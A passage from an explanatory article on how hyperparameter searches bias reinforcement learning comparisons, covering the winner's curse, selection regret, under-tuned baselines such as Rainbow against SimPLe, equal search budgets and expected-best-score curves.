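$$10(0.3)^3(0.7)^2 + 5(0.3)^4(0.7) + (0.3)^5 \approx 0.163$$

Each configuration has about a 16% chance of reaching a median of 1,000, so all 12 miss it with probability $0.837^{12}$, or about 12%. In the other 88% of sweeps, at least one configuration reaches it, and the researcher reports a method that solves the task. If the researcher trains that configuration on five new seeds, its chance of a successful median is still 16%. With 96 configurations, at least one successful median is practically certain.

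The winner's median averages 882 in the sweep and 163 on new seeds, a bias of 719 points. Ranking by the mean is less misleading, but the best of 12 five-seed means still averages about 645 when the true mean is 300, a bias of 345 points. The bell-curve formula gives a bias of 334 for the mean, close to the exact value, but about 600 for the median, well below 719.

Medians that take only two values also produce many ties. Suppose one of the 12 configurations is truly better and succeeds in 60% of its runs. Its median is 1,000 in 68% of sweeps, but on average almost two of the other 11 configurations also have a median of 1,000. A researcher who breaks ties at random therefore selects the better configuration only 31% of the time.

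This happens on two tasks in *RLDiscover* (Li, Ge and colleagues, 2026). RLDiscover is a system in which a language model repeatedly edits the code of a reinforcement learning method, and an automatic procedure trains and scores each version. On a robot pick-and-place task, the best version scored 2.9, 2,887.3 and 3.9 on three seeds. The mean is 965, which the paper's main table lists as 141 times the baseline's score. The median is 3.9, below the baseline's mean of 6.8.

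On Mountain Car, each run of the best version either solved the task, scoring near −130, or failed, scoring exactly −200. Three seeds averaged −178.6 because two of them failed. Ten seeds averaged −144.9, with eight successes. Bad luck made the three-seed average too low, which can easily happen to a single configuration that was not selected for its score.

### Optimistic bias and selection regret

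A noisy sweep can overestimate the winner's score, and it can also pick the wrong winner. Optimistic bias measures the overestimate. Selection regret measures the effect of picking the wrong winner. It is the true score of the best configuration minus the true score of the one selected.

In the sweep of B, the regret is zero because all 96 configurations are equally good, but the winner's reported score still has an optimistic bias of 134 points. If the researcher trains the winner again on new seeds and reports only those runs, the new score has no optimistic bias. Any regret remains, because the new runs measure whichever configuration the sweep picked. Patterson and colleagues stress in their 2023 guide that 100 new runs can give a very precise score for the wrong configuration.

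With bell curves, the regret has a formula too. The best true score in the sweep averages $m_K\,t$ above the mean and the winner's true score $m_K\,t^2/\sqrt{t^2+s^2}$ above it, so the regret is the difference. For 96 configurations and a standard error of 53.6:

| Standard deviation of true scores (t) | Optimistic bias | Selection regret |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 134 | 0 |
| 50 | 98 | 40 |
| 100 | 63 | 30 |
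| 200 | 35 | 17 |

The bias falls steadily as the configurations become more different. The regret rises and then falls, and is largest when the real differences are about as big as the noise. This is because a wrong choice reduces performance only slightly when the configurations are nearly equal, and wrong choices are rare when they are very different.

The bias is larger than the regret in every row, which follows from the inequality. The winner's reported score exceeds the best true score by the bias minus the regret, and by the inequality this difference is never negative on average. When t is 100, the winner's reported score of 1,283 is 63 points above its true score but only 33 above the best true score in the sweep.

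A bigger search can still be worthwhile. With t at 100, going from 12 configurations to 96 raises the winner's true score from 1,144 to 1,220 on average, while its reported score rises more, from 1,185 to 1,283. In a particular sweep, though, the extra search can replace a good configuration with a worse one that got a lucky score. *Overtuning in Hyperparameter Optimization* (2025) calls this "overtuning", meaning that aggressive optimization of noisy scores leads to a configuration that performs worse on unseen data. The paper distinguishes it from the related ideas of meta-overfitting and test regret.

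Papers do not always distinguish between choosing a worse configuration and overestimating the chosen one's score. In their 2024 benchmark paper, Patterson and colleagues ran every DQN setting 250 times on six small tasks to find the best one. They then simulated sweeps with fewer seeds by drawing from these runs, and measured how much worse the chosen setting's true performance was than the best setting's. They call this loss "bias", but it is selection regret. It was substantial with ten seeds or fewer and approached zero as the number of seeds grew. From this they conclude that published results are often highly optimistic. That is probably right, since the same noise causes both problems, but they didn't measure the winner's reported score, so their results don't show how optimistic published results are.

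### What happened when researchers tried new seeds

Researchers can measure optimistic bias directly by comparing the winning configuration's score on the tuning seeds, which they used to choose it, with its score on separate test seeds. Eimer, Lindauer and Raileanu (2023) made this comparison in *Hyperparameters in Reinforcement Learning and How To Tune Them* for three automatic search methods: random search, DEHB and PB2. DEHB is an evolutionary method that screens many configurations with short training runs and continues training only the best. PB2 trains a group of agents together and can change their hyperparameters during training.

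They tuned PPO on Acrobot, where the agent swings a two-jointed arm up to a target height, and SAC (soft actor-critic, a method for continuous actions) on Pendulum. Each search had a budget of ten full training runs and scored its configurations on one, three, five or ten seeds. They then trained the chosen configuration on ten test seeds. Each cell below gives the average score on the tuning seeds, then the average on the test seeds. Lower scores are better, and an Acrobot agent that never reaches the target scores 500.

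| Task and tuning seeds | DEHB | PB2 | Random search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acrobot, 1 | 71 → 341 | 305 → 354 | 78 → 137 |
| Acrobot, 3 | 76 → 381 | 301 → 411 | 88 → 99 |
| Acrobot, 5 | 79 → 465 | 229 → 472 | 89 → 117 |
| Acrobot, 10 | 156 → 465 | 405 → 474 | 108 → 100 |
| Pendulum, 1 | 112 → 151 | 78 → 841 | 89 → 168 |
| Pendulum, 3 | 125 → 145 | 133 → 171 | 151 → 159 |
| Pendulum, 5 | 127 → 350 | 134 → 661 | 135 → 398 |
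| Pendulum, 10 | 742 → 319 | 282 → 469 | 145 → 150 |

The score got worse on new seeds in 22 of the 24 cells, as expected from the inequality. With random search, the gap shrank from 59 to 11 on Acrobot and from 80 to 8 on Pendulum when the number of seeds went from one to three, roughly as the formula predicts.

Other results in the table got worse with more tuning seeds, although more seeds should make the choice better. DEHB's test scores on Acrobot worsened as the number of tuning seeds went from one to five, and random search did much worse on Pendulum with five seeds than with three. Eimer and colleagues suggest that scoring every configuration on several seeds makes the search harder. Unstable figures may also be part of the explanation. The 398 for random search has a standard deviation of 486 across repeated searches, so one or two bad searches could have produced it.

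DEHB's collapse on Acrobot is also too large to be explained by luck in choosing a maximum. With five tuning seeds, its configurations averaged 79 in tuning and 465 in testing. If a successful agent scores about 79 and a failed one 500, then only about one test run in 12 succeeded. A configuration with that success rate would succeed in all five tuning runs about four times in a million, and the search tried far too few configurations to make that likely. Something else must have differed between tuning and testing. The result is a good reason to use test seeds, but it doesn't measure the winner's curse.

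The researchers also ran larger tests on simulated robots (Brax) and procedurally generated video games (Procgen), repeating each search three times with five tuning seeds and ten test seeds. On Brax, random search overfitted to the tuning seeds when it got 64 training runs instead of 16, which fits the pattern of the bias growing with the size of the search. On the Procgen game Bigfish, one of PB2's results was about five times worse on the test seeds than on the tuning seeds.

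Li and colleagues found much smaller drops. Each RLDiscover search screened about 230 versions of a method with short runs, trained the five most promising in full on three seeds, and kept the best. For PPO and DQN, the researchers then trained the winners again. On a scale where 1 is roughly the top score for the task, the new scores were lower than the original ones by 0.001 to 0.071 on seven of nine tasks and higher on the other two. The researchers report the new scores and explain that selection had biased the original ones upwards.

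Seven drops out of nine is weak evidence on its own, since nine coin tosses give seven or more heads about 9% of the time. Small drops are expected when the final choice is among only five versions. The paper's protocol also specifies the same three seeds for every full evaluation. If the new runs used them, some of the winners' luck may have carried over and made the drops smaller than they would be with new seeds.

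In Metoyer (2026), in *Found by Search, Broken by a Shortcut*, the two halves of one experiment point in opposite directions. The study searched for an extra reward that would help PPO agents explore small grid worlds with keys and doors. It compared random search with CMA-ES, a method that gradually concentrates its candidates around those that have scored well. Each search tried 120 candidates, training each one with three seeds on two tasks, and scored them by the area under the curve of the success rate. The three best candidates from each search then got ten new seeds per task:

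| Search method | Score in the search | Score on new seeds | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| CMA-ES | 0.707 | 0.587 | −0.120 |
| CMA-ES | 0.692 | 0.596 | −0.096 |
| CMA-ES | 0.676 | 0.497 | −0.179 |
| Random search | 0.610 | 0.632 | +0.022 |
| Random search | 0.584 | 0.626 | +0.042 |
| Random search | 0.510 | 0.619 | +0.108 |

All three CMA-ES finalists had ranked above all three from random search, but the order reversed completely with the new seeds. Metoyer notes that a winner's curse fits the CMA-ES drops but does not predict the rises for random search. The new seeds may have been more or less favorable than the old ones, and the processors assigned by the cloud provider added noise. The study did not test either explanation.

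The formula for unequal configurations explains part of the contrast. CMA-ES's later candidates are close together, so many of them nearly tie and the bias is large. Random search spreads its candidates over the whole range, so the real differences are larger and the bias is smaller. The formula therefore gives a smaller drop for random search, but it never gives a rise on average.

A third set of runs suggests that at least some of the rise was chance. Metoyer later trained the chosen reward from each search with 20 more seeds per task. The CMA-ES reward averaged 0.593 over the same two tasks, nearly the same as its 0.596 on the ten seeds. The random-search reward averaged 0.581, down from 0.632 and below the 0.610 it scored in the original search. Metoyer had picked that reward because its 0.632 was the highest of three scores on new seeds, so the 0.632 was also biased somewhat upward.

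## How selection can make a new method look better than its baseline

On average, the researcher's chart shows A at 1,087 and B at 1,134, although both methods truly score 1,000, so the whole gap in this example is luck. In a real comparison, the gap also includes any true advantage B has and any effect of tuning one method better than the other.

### The three parts of a reported gap

Suppose each method has an ideal configuration, the best of all the settings anyone could try, and call its true score $\mu^*$. The researcher's grid may not contain it. The sweep selects some configuration with true score $\mu_w$ and reports a score $x_w$ for it. The reported score is then

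$$x_w = \mu^* - d + e, \qquad d = \mu^* - \mu_w, \qquad e = x_w - \mu_w$$

Here d is the tuning shortfall, the distance between the selected configuration and the ideal one. The other term, e, is the luck in the reported score, and its average over many sweeps is the optimistic bias. Subtracting A's score from B's gives

$$x^B - x^A = \underbrace{(\mu^*_B - \mu^*_A)}_{\text{true difference}} + \underbrace{(d_A - d_B)}_{\text{tuning difference}} + \underbrace{(e_B - e_A)}_{\text{luck difference}}$$

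People who claim that B is better than A usually mean the true difference. The tuning difference favours B when A's chosen configuration is further from A's best than B's is from B's best. This can happen because A's grid missed the good settings, or because noise led A's sweep to pick the wrong configuration (selection regret). The luck difference tends to favour B when B's sweep had more configurations or noisier runs than A's.

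A reader of the chart sees only the sum. On average, running both winners again on new seeds removes only the luck difference.

### Three versions of the running example

In the sweep of A and B, the whole gap comes from a difference in luck, which averages 133.5 − 87.3, or about 46 points. All 108 configurations are equally good, so each is equally likely to have the highest median. Since 96 of them belong to B, B comes out on top with probability 96/108, or about 89%, whether or not the scores follow a bell curve.

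The table compares this experiment with two others, using the same bell-curve assumptions as before.

| Comparison | B's average lead | Standard deviation of the lead | Chance that B leads |
|---|---|---|---|
| A has 12 configurations, B has 96 | 46 | 38 | 89% |
| Both have 12 | 0 | 43 | 50% |
| Both have 12, B's runs are twice as noisy | 87 | 68 | 91% |

When both methods get 12 configurations, the false gap is zero on average, but it can still be large in a single experiment. In about one experiment in seven, B leads by at least 46 points, which was its average lead with unequal grids. A leads by that much equally often. If researchers publish only the experiments in which their new method comes out ahead, the published leads will average about 34 points, even though both methods had equal grids.

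Now suppose that B's single runs have a standard deviation of 200 instead of 100, while its true score stays at 1,000. The standard error of its five-seed medians doubles to 107 points, and its optimistic bias doubles to about 175. B gains about 87 points over A because its runs vary more, and it wins nine experiments in ten, even though the researcher gave both methods the same grid and the same number of seeds. The researcher would need roughly four times as many seeds for B to bring its standard error down to about A's.

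### When the biases cancel

Selection can favour one method even when both have equally many configurations and equally noisy runs. Suppose that A and B each have 12 configurations and that their best configurations are equally good, but B's are all tied while A's true scores have a standard deviation of 100. The bias formula from the previous section gives about 41 points for A and 87 for B, a difference of 46 points in B's favour. A's sweep can also pick a configuration that isn't its best, which lowers the true score of its pick by 19 points on average (the regret), whereas B has no worse configuration to pick. B's best configuration therefore appears 65 points better than A's, although the two are equally good. B's real advantage is that it is easier to tune, which a chart of the two winners doesn't show.

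The biases are therefore sure to cancel on average when the two sweeps have the same number of configurations, the same noise, and the same spread of true scores near the top. Otherwise they cancel only by coincidence. For instance, B's 96 tied configurations would have the same bias as A's 12 if B had about 12 seeds per configuration instead of five. A researcher can match the number of configurations exactly, estimate the noise roughly, and usually only guess at the spread of true scores.

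### Wrong rankings in 10,000 simulated papers

In the 2024 study that ran every DQN setting 250 times on six small tasks, Patterson and colleagues also measured how often this kind of comparison goes wrong with real agents. They compared four methods. DQN and DeepQ use neural networks and differ only in how they penalize prediction errors. QLearning and ESARSA use tile coding, an older technique that divides the observations into overlapping grids of tiles and learns a value for each tile.

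Every method got the same 250 runs per configuration and task, with 48 configurations for each neural method and 72 for each tile-coding method, for a total of 360,000 runs. They treated the ranking of the four methods from all this data as the truth. Then they simulated 10,000 papers, each of which had only a few runs per configuration, drawn at random from the 250. The processor time they give for these experiments leaves no room for running the winners again, so each simulated paper evidently ranked the methods by the same runs that it used for tuning. This table shows how often the ranking was wrong:

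| Task | 3 runs | 10 runs | 30 runs | 100 runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acrobot | 47% | 31% | 22% | 1% |
| Cartpole | 7% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Cliff World | 54% | 19% | 14% | 0% |
| Lunar Lander | 16% | 7% | 1% | 0% |
| Mountain Car | 22% | 9% | 7% | 0% |
| Puddle World | 18% | 16% | 8% | 0% |

A paper that ranked four methods on Cliff World using three runs was more likely to get the order wrong than right. A ranking counts as wrong if any two methods are in the wrong order, even two that are nearly tied, so the error rate doesn't show how often the best method lost first place. Random guessing would be wrong 96% of the time, since four methods have 24 possible orders.

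Thirty runs would ordinarily be plenty to compare two averages that differ by a reasonable amount. Patterson and colleagues attribute the failures of 30-run comparisons here to two problems that make each other worse. The scores are skewed or have two peaks, so their averages stabilise slowly, and each method's best configuration has to be chosen from dozens using those averages. For example, suppose that a method has 48 configurations and that each fails badly in one run out of 20. Each configuration has a 21% chance of completing 30 runs without a failure, so about ten of the 48 would look free of failures, and the sweep would favour them.

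The unequal grids probably mattered less. If all the configurations had the same true score, trying 72 instead of 48 would raise the winner's score by only about 0.16 standard errors. Differences between the methods in noise and in the spread of true scores could easily have a larger effect.

A hundred runs nearly solved the problem, but they would take some 22,000 hours of processor time, based on about 2,208 hours for the version with ten runs. That is two and a half years on one processor core, for tasks that are tiny by current standards.

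### Baselines that got little tuning

All four methods in that simulation got a thorough search. This is unusual because of what Patterson and colleagues call the "designer's curse" in their 2023 guide. Someone who has spent months on a new method knows which settings suit it and which tasks it performs well on, but may have only just started using the baseline.

They imagine a researcher who has just invented DeepQ and compares it with a freely available DQN on Lunar Lander, a task in which the agent lands a small spacecraft. The DQN uses default hyperparameters tuned for another task, and DeepQ looks much better. When they retuned DQN for Lunar Lander, its learning curve improved greatly. The first chart would have led readers to credit DeepQ with an advantage that came largely from the baseline's settings. In the three-part split, the baseline's tuning shortfall was large, and running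 more seeds would have made the estimate of the gap more precise without removing that shortfall.

The problem is worse for a paper that claims to fix a failure of the baseline. One good configuration is enough to show that the new method works, but showing that the baseline fails requires ruling out every reasonable configuration of it. A fair test of such a claim therefore needs more work on the baseline than on the new method.

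Patterson and colleagues also re-examined the well-known comparison of SAC with DDPG on HalfCheetah in the 2018 paper by Haarnoja and colleagues that introduced SAC. They used 30 runs per method instead of the original five. When they followed the paper's description, they got a lower average for SAC than the original reported. The published code often began training with 10,000 random actions, which the paper did not mention, and adding this phase raised the average to the original level. The spread between runs was still wider than in the original. They came closest to the published curves by keeping the best five of the 30 seeds, which they did only to see whether it would reproduce the result. That doesn't prove that the original researchers selected seeds, since a narrow spread can also come from having only five runs.

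They then replaced the baseline's settings with tuned ones from a public library and changed the random noise that DDPG adds to its actions. DDPG scored far better than in the original paper. Without the opening phase of random actions, it was competitive with SAC and probably better. They also found a possible bug in the older software around the environment that may have held DDPG back. HalfCheetah is only one of several environments used to judge SAC, so this result is weak evidence about which method is better in general. But it shows that much of the published gap on HalfCheetah came from how the baseline was run.

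### Older methods that caught up

Two episodes from 2019 and 2020 made researchers more wary of such gaps. The first involved exploration bonuses, which reward an agent for reaching unfamiliar situations. Researchers developed many of them on Montezuma's Revenge, an Atari game in which rewards are so rare that an agent acting partly at random hardly ever finds one. Scores on the game rose quickly, but the papers often changed several things at once. In *Benchmarking Bonus-Based Exploration Methods on the Arcade Learning Environment*, Taïga, Fedus and colleagues (2019) list longer training, different network architectures and new hyperparameters as confounding factors. One bonus method had trained on 1.97 billion frames of the game, compared with 100 million for an older one.

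A longer study, *On Bonus-Based Exploration Methods in the Arcade Learning Environment* (Taïga, Fedus and colleagues, 2021), tested every method with the same agent for 200 million frames. The agent was Rainbow, a version of DQN that combines several improvements. The baseline was epsilon-greedy exploration, in which the agent occasionally takes a random action. On Montezuma's Revenge, the exploration bonuses did help, and three of the four averaged close to 5,000 points. A newer bonus did no better than an older one. At 200 million frames, every method beat the score in its original paper, because Rainbow is a stronger learner than the DQN variants used in those papers.

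The benefit of the exploration bonuses hardly extended beyond Montezuma's Revenge. On six other games with rare rewards, epsilon-greedy did about as well as the bonuses, and much better on one of them, Gravitar. Across 60 games, the bonuses raised scores on a few and lowered them about as much on others. The researchers had tuned the bonuses on Montezuma's Revenge, so they retuned two of them on five easier games to check whether this explained the result. Scores rose on those five games but not on other easy ones. They concluded that changes of architecture may explain the recent progress on Montezuma's Revenge better than improved exploration.

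Their comparison may underrate the bonuses. They kept Rainbow's original hyperparameters to avoid favouring any one bonus, but a bonus might do better with an agent tuned around it. They also left out extra techniques that some of the original papers had combined with their bonuses, and they acknowledge in the workshop version that such techniques were critical to one method's final performance. The study therefore shows that the bonuses alone contributed little, but not that the complete original systems performed poorly.

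The second episode is about learning from very little data. In *Model-Based Reinforcement Learning for Atari*, Kaiser, Babaeizadeh and colleagues (2019) introduced SimPLe, which learns to predict a game's next frames and then trains an agent in that simulated game. With 100,000 steps in the real game, SimPLe beat Rainbow on most of 26 games. They also tuned Rainbow, listing a grid of 96 hyperparameter combinations, as many as B has in the running example, and training each with five seeds.

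However, the search tuned the hyperparameters for the wrong setting. It used a single game, Pong, and ran for a million steps, ten times as many as in the comparison. The winning configuration scored 20.6 on Pong after a million steps, close to the maximum of 21, but only −19.5 after 100,000 steps, barely better than random play. It also started learning only after 20,000 steps, a fifth of the data in the comparison.

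van Hasselt, Hessel and Aslanides (2019), in *When to use parametric models in reinforcement learning?*, made three main changes to Rainbow for the smaller amount of data. All three went against the values that the Pong search had picked:

| Setting | Picked by the search on Pong | van Hasselt and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Steps per network update | 4 | 1 |
| Steps before learning starts | 20,000 | 1,600 |
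| Future rewards counted directly in each update | 3 | 20 |

The search grid included an update at every step but only 1 and 3 for the number of rewards. The changed Rainbow matched SimPLe's median score over the 26 games after 70,000 steps, and its median was about 25% higher after 100,000. It beat SimPLe on 17 games. Van Hasselt and colleagues say they did not tune exhaustively and expect more tuning to improve it further.

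Kielak (2020), in *Importance of using appropriate baselines for evaluation of data-efficiency*, argued that the new methods owed their gains to training their networks more on each piece of data. SimPLe's simulated games gave its agent far more practice per real step than Rainbow got. When Kielak let Rainbow make eight updates per step instead of one every four steps, it beat the tuned Rainbow from the SimPLe paper on all 26 games and split the games with SimPLe, 13 each. Its median score was over ten percentage points higher than SimPLe's, on a scale where an average human scores 100%, and it trained within a day, while SimPLe took more than three weeks. A similar change to DQN shrank the lead of another method, EBU (episodic backward update), from 20 games out of 25 to 14.

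Neither paper proves that Rainbow is better than SimPLe. If each game were a coin toss, Rainbow would win 17 or more of the 26 about 8% of the time. Kielak chose eight updates because that number gave the best results, and compared new runs of Rainbow with SimPLe's published scores, so Rainbow, the older method, got the extra tuning. But both papers show that SimPLe's large lead disappeared when the baseline got suitable settings, which is enough for their argument.

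The retuned Rainbow of van Hasselt and colleagues became a standard baseline called DER, which later appeared to lose to CURL because of unequal scoring. Schmidt and Schmied also found room to improve Rainbow. In *Fast and Data-Efficient Training of Rainbow* (2021), they modified it until it came close to the original's median score with a twentieth of the data.

Castro (2025), in *The Formalism-Implementation Gap in Reinforcement Learning Research*, cites the SimPLe episode as evidence that hyperparameters often matter more to a method's performance than its mathematical properties. Castro also cites DQN, which improved significantly when researchers changed only the optimizer, the rule that turns errors into weight updates. Castro describes the retuned Rainbow as significantly stronger than SimPLe, but 17 wins with five seeds don't support a claim that strong.

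Korkmaz (2026), in *Principled Analysis of Deep Reinforcement Learning Evaluation and Design Paradigms*, also questions whether Rainbow was the right baseline. Studies limited to 100,000 steps, including those that introduced SimPLe, DER and CURL, compared their methods with the kind of agent that ranked highest after 200 million frames. Korkmaz proves, for a simplified mathematical setting, that a learner with less capacity can do better when data is scarce and worse when it is plentiful. In large Atari experiments, rankings also changed with the amount of data. By this argument, a low-data method can beat a carefully tuned Rainbow and still do worse than a simpler agent that nobody included in the comparison.

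### What a larger search really finds

A researcher who tried 96 configurations can reply that the extra search found settings that produce better agents, as retuning did for Rainbow. This reply is often correct. Suppose that both methods' configurations have the same distribution of true scores, with a standard deviation of 100 as in the earlier example. B's winner then leads by 98 points on average, of which 76 are a real improvement in the selected configuration and 22 are luck. Someone who wants a working agent benefits from the 76 points.

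However, those points come from the difference in tuning. A would have gained them too if the researcher had tried 84 more of its configurations, so they are not evidence that B's extra term helps.

The reply is stronger when only B has more to search, because its new term adds settings that A lacks. Patterson and colleagues accept that a new method may deserve near-optimal tuning at first, if someone could plausibly make its new hyperparameters adjust themselves later. But if B's grid includes a coefficient of zero for the new term, it contains every configuration of A. B's best true score then can't be lower than A's, even if the term is useless, so a small lead for B means little even without noise. Patterson and colleagues also note that repeated or extensive tuning favours laboratories with more computing power, even under the more robust procedure they propose for comparing methods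 across many environments.

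## Giving every method an equal search

If the researcher searches A as hard as B, the false gap between them disappears on average. "As hard" can mean several things, depending partly on what the researcher searches and how.

### Hyperparameters and ranges

Researchers often tune two or three hyperparameters and leave the rest at inherited values. Eimer and colleagues varied 7 to 11 hyperparameters of DQN, SAC and PPO in a range of environments, with five seeds per setting. The worst value scored within one standard deviation of the best in only 7 of 126 cases. One or two hyperparameters had most of the influence in each environment, but which ones varied between environments. For PPO, the learning rate mattered most on Acrobot, while the clip range, which limits how far an update can change the agent's behaviour, mattered most on Pendulum. Eimer and colleagues therefore recommend tuning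 as many hyperparameters as possible.

Each hyperparameter needs a range and a spacing. The effect of changing a learning rate depends on the ratio between the old and new values, so researchers commonly step through powers of 2. Drawing learning rates uniformly between 0.00001 and 0.01 would put about 90% of them above 0.001. Drawing their logarithms uniformly instead would put about a third of them in each factor of ten.

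Patterson and colleagues, in their 2023 guide, advise plotting the score against the hyperparameter values tried. If the curve is smooth and peaks inside the range, the range was probably suitable. If the peak is sharp, the researcher should try more values around it. If the best value is at one end of the range, a better one may lie outside, so the researcher should widen the range.

The winning configuration alone is a poor guide to whether the search range was wide enough. If A's four learning rates are equally good, the highest median will fall on one of the two end values half the time by chance. Averaging each learning rate's scores over the other settings gives a less noisy comparison. Any values the researcher then adds should count toward the tuning budget. A fifth learning rate adds 3 configurations to A's grid and 24 to B's.

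*JumpStart Your Policy Learning with Lessons from 160,000 Training Runs* has a check for ranges that are too narrow, for use in searches too large for anyone to inspect every plot. It measures the share of trials with at least one hyperparameter within 5% of either end of its range, and compares that share between the best tenth of trials and all trials. A high share is normal, since a random draw of four hyperparameters has a 34% chance of landing near some edge, but a range that is too narrow should make the share higher among the best trials. Across the algorithms, the median difference was 0.1 percentage points and the largest was 4.8. The check could still miss a narrow range for one hyperparameter on one dataset. Part of the search also used an optimiser that steers later trials towards good regions, which would pull all the trials towards a good edge and hide the difference.

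### Grid, random search or an optimiser

Seven hyperparameters with three values each give a grid of 2,187 configurations, which is why Eimer and colleagues left grids out of their comparison. A grid also tries the same values repeatedly. A's 12 configurations contain only four learning rates, so if the entropy coefficient makes no difference, the researcher has tried four settings three times each. Twelve random draws would try 12 learning rates. A researcher can also stop a random search at any point, whereas a half-finished grid leaves out whole regions of the search space.

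An optimiser such as DEHB can also save runs. With a budget of ten full runs, the three searches that Eimer and colleagues compared mostly rivalled the best single run from sweeps of 125 runs. But those scores came from the tuning seeds, and DEHB's score of 71 on Acrobot became 341 on new seeds.

Their larger experiment gives better evidence because they scored the chosen configurations on test seeds. The hand-tuned settings for the Procgen games came from a search of 810 runs. With 64 runs, DEHB had an average rank of 1.0 on three games, against 1.3 for the hand-tuned settings. Random search did worse, and its rank was no better with 64 runs than with 16. Three games is a small sample, but DEHB did at least as well as the hand-tuned settings on them with about a twelfth of the runs.

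The researcher should use the same kind of search for every method. If the search uses an optimiser, Patterson and colleagues recommend giving each method the same number of iterations, and using the same number of steps and seeds in each evaluation. DEHB gives most of its candidates only a short run, so total training steps measure its budget better than the number of configurations does.

### The equal-count rule

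Patterson and colleagues say that, at a minimum, a sweep should give every method the same number of configurations, even if one has more hyperparameters. In their example, one method has a single hyperparameter, η, and the other has two, α and β. The researcher tries six values of η, the powers of 2 from $2^{-6}$ to $2^{-1}$. For the other method, the researcher combines three values of α ($2^{-5}$, $2^{-3}$ and $2^{-2}$) with two values of β (0.1 and 0.5), which also gives six configurations.

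The researcher could cut B to 12 configurations, for instance three learning rates, two entropy coefficients and two coefficients for the new term, for 120 runs in total. Alternatively, the researcher could give A 96 configurations, say 12 learning rates and eight entropy coefficients, for 960 runs in total. The false lead averages zero either way, but the larger search makes it less likely that either method loses because the search missed its good settings.

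One objection to giving every method the same number of trials is that the trials cover a larger search space more thinly. Berthelot and colleagues ran 30 trials for each method, but theirs had 14 hyperparameters to search and the others had 10 or 11. They therefore describe their method's results as a lower bound on what a search scaled to the size of its space would find.

How much this matters depends on how many hyperparameters are important. Suppose a good agent needs each important hyperparameter to fall in the best third of its range. With three important ones, a random draw succeeds once in 27 tries, and 30 draws have a 68% chance of containing a success. With five, that 68% chance falls to 12%. Hyperparameters that make no difference don't affect these chances in a random search, but they use up configurations in a grid search.

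A small test by Eimer and colleagues is consistent with this objection. They kept the budget at ten full runs but widened the search from the learning rate alone to all of a method's hyperparameters. Random search then did worse, with its score rising from 78 to 83 on Acrobot and from 89 to 144 on Pendulum (lower is better). The scores varied a lot between repeats, and one optimiser improved on Pendulum, so this is weak evidence that tuning every hyperparameter needs a larger budget.

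The thin coverage of B's larger space is also a reason to give both methods the same number of configurations. Anyone who adopts B will have to tune its extra hyperparameter, and an equal count makes the comparison reflect that added difficulty. A researcher who gave B more configurations would be measuring how well B performs after a longer search, and would need to say so.

Another objection is that the searches may start from unequal places, since a baseline's default settings come from an earlier search that the count leaves out. *JumpStart* gives an idea of how much such a search can help. For each algorithm, the researchers took the best tenth of trials on some environments and used the median value of each hyperparameter as a new default. On 25 other environments, a software library's defaults had an IQM of 0.47, the new defaults 0.70 and fully tuned agents 0.93, on a scale where random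 play scores 0 and the policy that generated the data scores 1. Defaults taken from suitable environments therefore gave half the improvement of full tuning, without any trials on the new environments.

The designer's curse works the other way, because the final grid for a new method is usually centred on settings its inventor already knows to work. Eimer and colleagues ask researchers who reuse settings to report where they came from and how they were tuned, and to retune if this information is missing. Patterson and colleagues go further and suggest handicapping one's own method, for example with a smaller network. In the running example, the researcher could give A 96 configurations and B only 12. A would then have an average advantage of 46 points from luck alone, so a lead for B would be more convincing.

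### Equal runs, steps or computing time

Testing the same number of configurations for each method uses equal computing time only if every run takes equally long. If B's extra term doubles its training time, 96 configurations of each method give B twice as much computing time. Someone with a fixed number of GPU hours would want to know which method does better within that limit, which is a good reason to give each method equal computing time.

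Computing time depends on the hardware, so Eimer and colleagues ask for comparable machines when time is the budget. It also depends on the code, so comparing methods by time can easily end up measuring how fast each program is. In *A Clean Slate for Offline RL*, Jackson, Berdica and colleagues (2025) rewrote a range of methods in a uniform style, and their versions trained on average 131.5 and 74.8 times faster than those in two leading libraries.

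Equal search time also brings back unequal configuration counts. If A tries 96 configurations in the time B tries 48, the score of A's winner has the larger optimistic bias, by about 14 points in the running example. Re-running both winners on new seeds removes this bias.

Environment steps are a better budget when experience is scarce, as with a physical robot, because they don't depend on the machine. However, they don't measure computation, so a method that trains its network heavily between steps looks more efficient than it is. For a comparison in a simulator, a sensible choice is to give each method the same number of configurations, seeds and steps per run, and to report its computing time beside its scores.

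### Budget curves

Any fixed search budget can favour one method, so some researchers report results for every budget up to the largest they tried. *Show Your Work* (Dodge, Gururangan and colleagues, 2019) introduced a curve for this in natural language processing. It plots the expected best score against the number of configurations drawn at random.

The researcher needs only one random search. Let its N scores in increasing order be $v_{(1)} \le \dots \le v_{(N)}$. Dodge and colleagues imagine drawing k of these scores, with repeats allowed, and keeping the highest. All k draws are at or below the i-th score with probability $(i/N)^k$, so the expected highest is

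$$\hat\theta_k = \sum_{i=1}^{N} v_{(i)}\left[\left(\frac{i}{N}\right)^k - \left(\frac{i-1}{N}\right)^k\right]$$

Tang, Lee and colleagues (2020), in *Showing Your Work Doesn't Always Work*, proved that this estimate is too low on average for any k above 1, unless the scores are all the same. With repeats allowed, some of the k draws are wasted on a configuration already drawn. Their unbiased version averages the highest score over every set of k different configurations:

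$$\hat U_k = \sum_{i=k}^{N} v_{(i)}\,\frac{\binom{i-1}{k-1}}{\binom{N}{k}}$$

Suppose a steady method's six configurations score 700, 720, 740, 760, 780 and 800, and a sensitive method's six score 0, 200, 400, 600, 800 and 1,000. Assume for now that luck doesn't affect these scores. For k = 2, there are 15 pairs of configurations. For the sensitive method, the best score in the pair is 1,000 in five pairs, 800 in four, 600 in three, 400 in two and 200 in one, so the average best score is 733.

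| Configurations tried (k) | Steady method, unbiased | Sensitive method, unbiased | Sensitive method, Dodge and colleagues' formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 750 | 500 | 500 |
| 2 | 773 | 733 | 694 |
| 3 | 785 | 850 | 792 |
| 4 | 792 | 920 | 849 |
| 6 | 800 | 1,000 | 912 |

The curves cross between two and three configurations, so the steady method is the better choice for someone who can try two and the sensitive method for someone who can try six. A chart of the two winning configurations shows only the result in the last row.

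The formula with repeats lowers the sensitive method's score by 88 points at k = 6, but the steady one's by only 9, because the sensitive method depends more on finding its best configuration. Tang and colleagues found such a case in a simulation based on real scores from two text classifiers. With 25 trials, the formula ranked the wrong classifier first for budgets of 20 to 25. They also showed that 95% confidence intervals made by resampling the scores contained the true value only about 70% of the time at k = 20, with 50 trials, because the sample usually lacks the true best configuration and resampling can't add it. Both problems shrink when k is well below N, so it is safer to run more trials than the largest budget on the chart.

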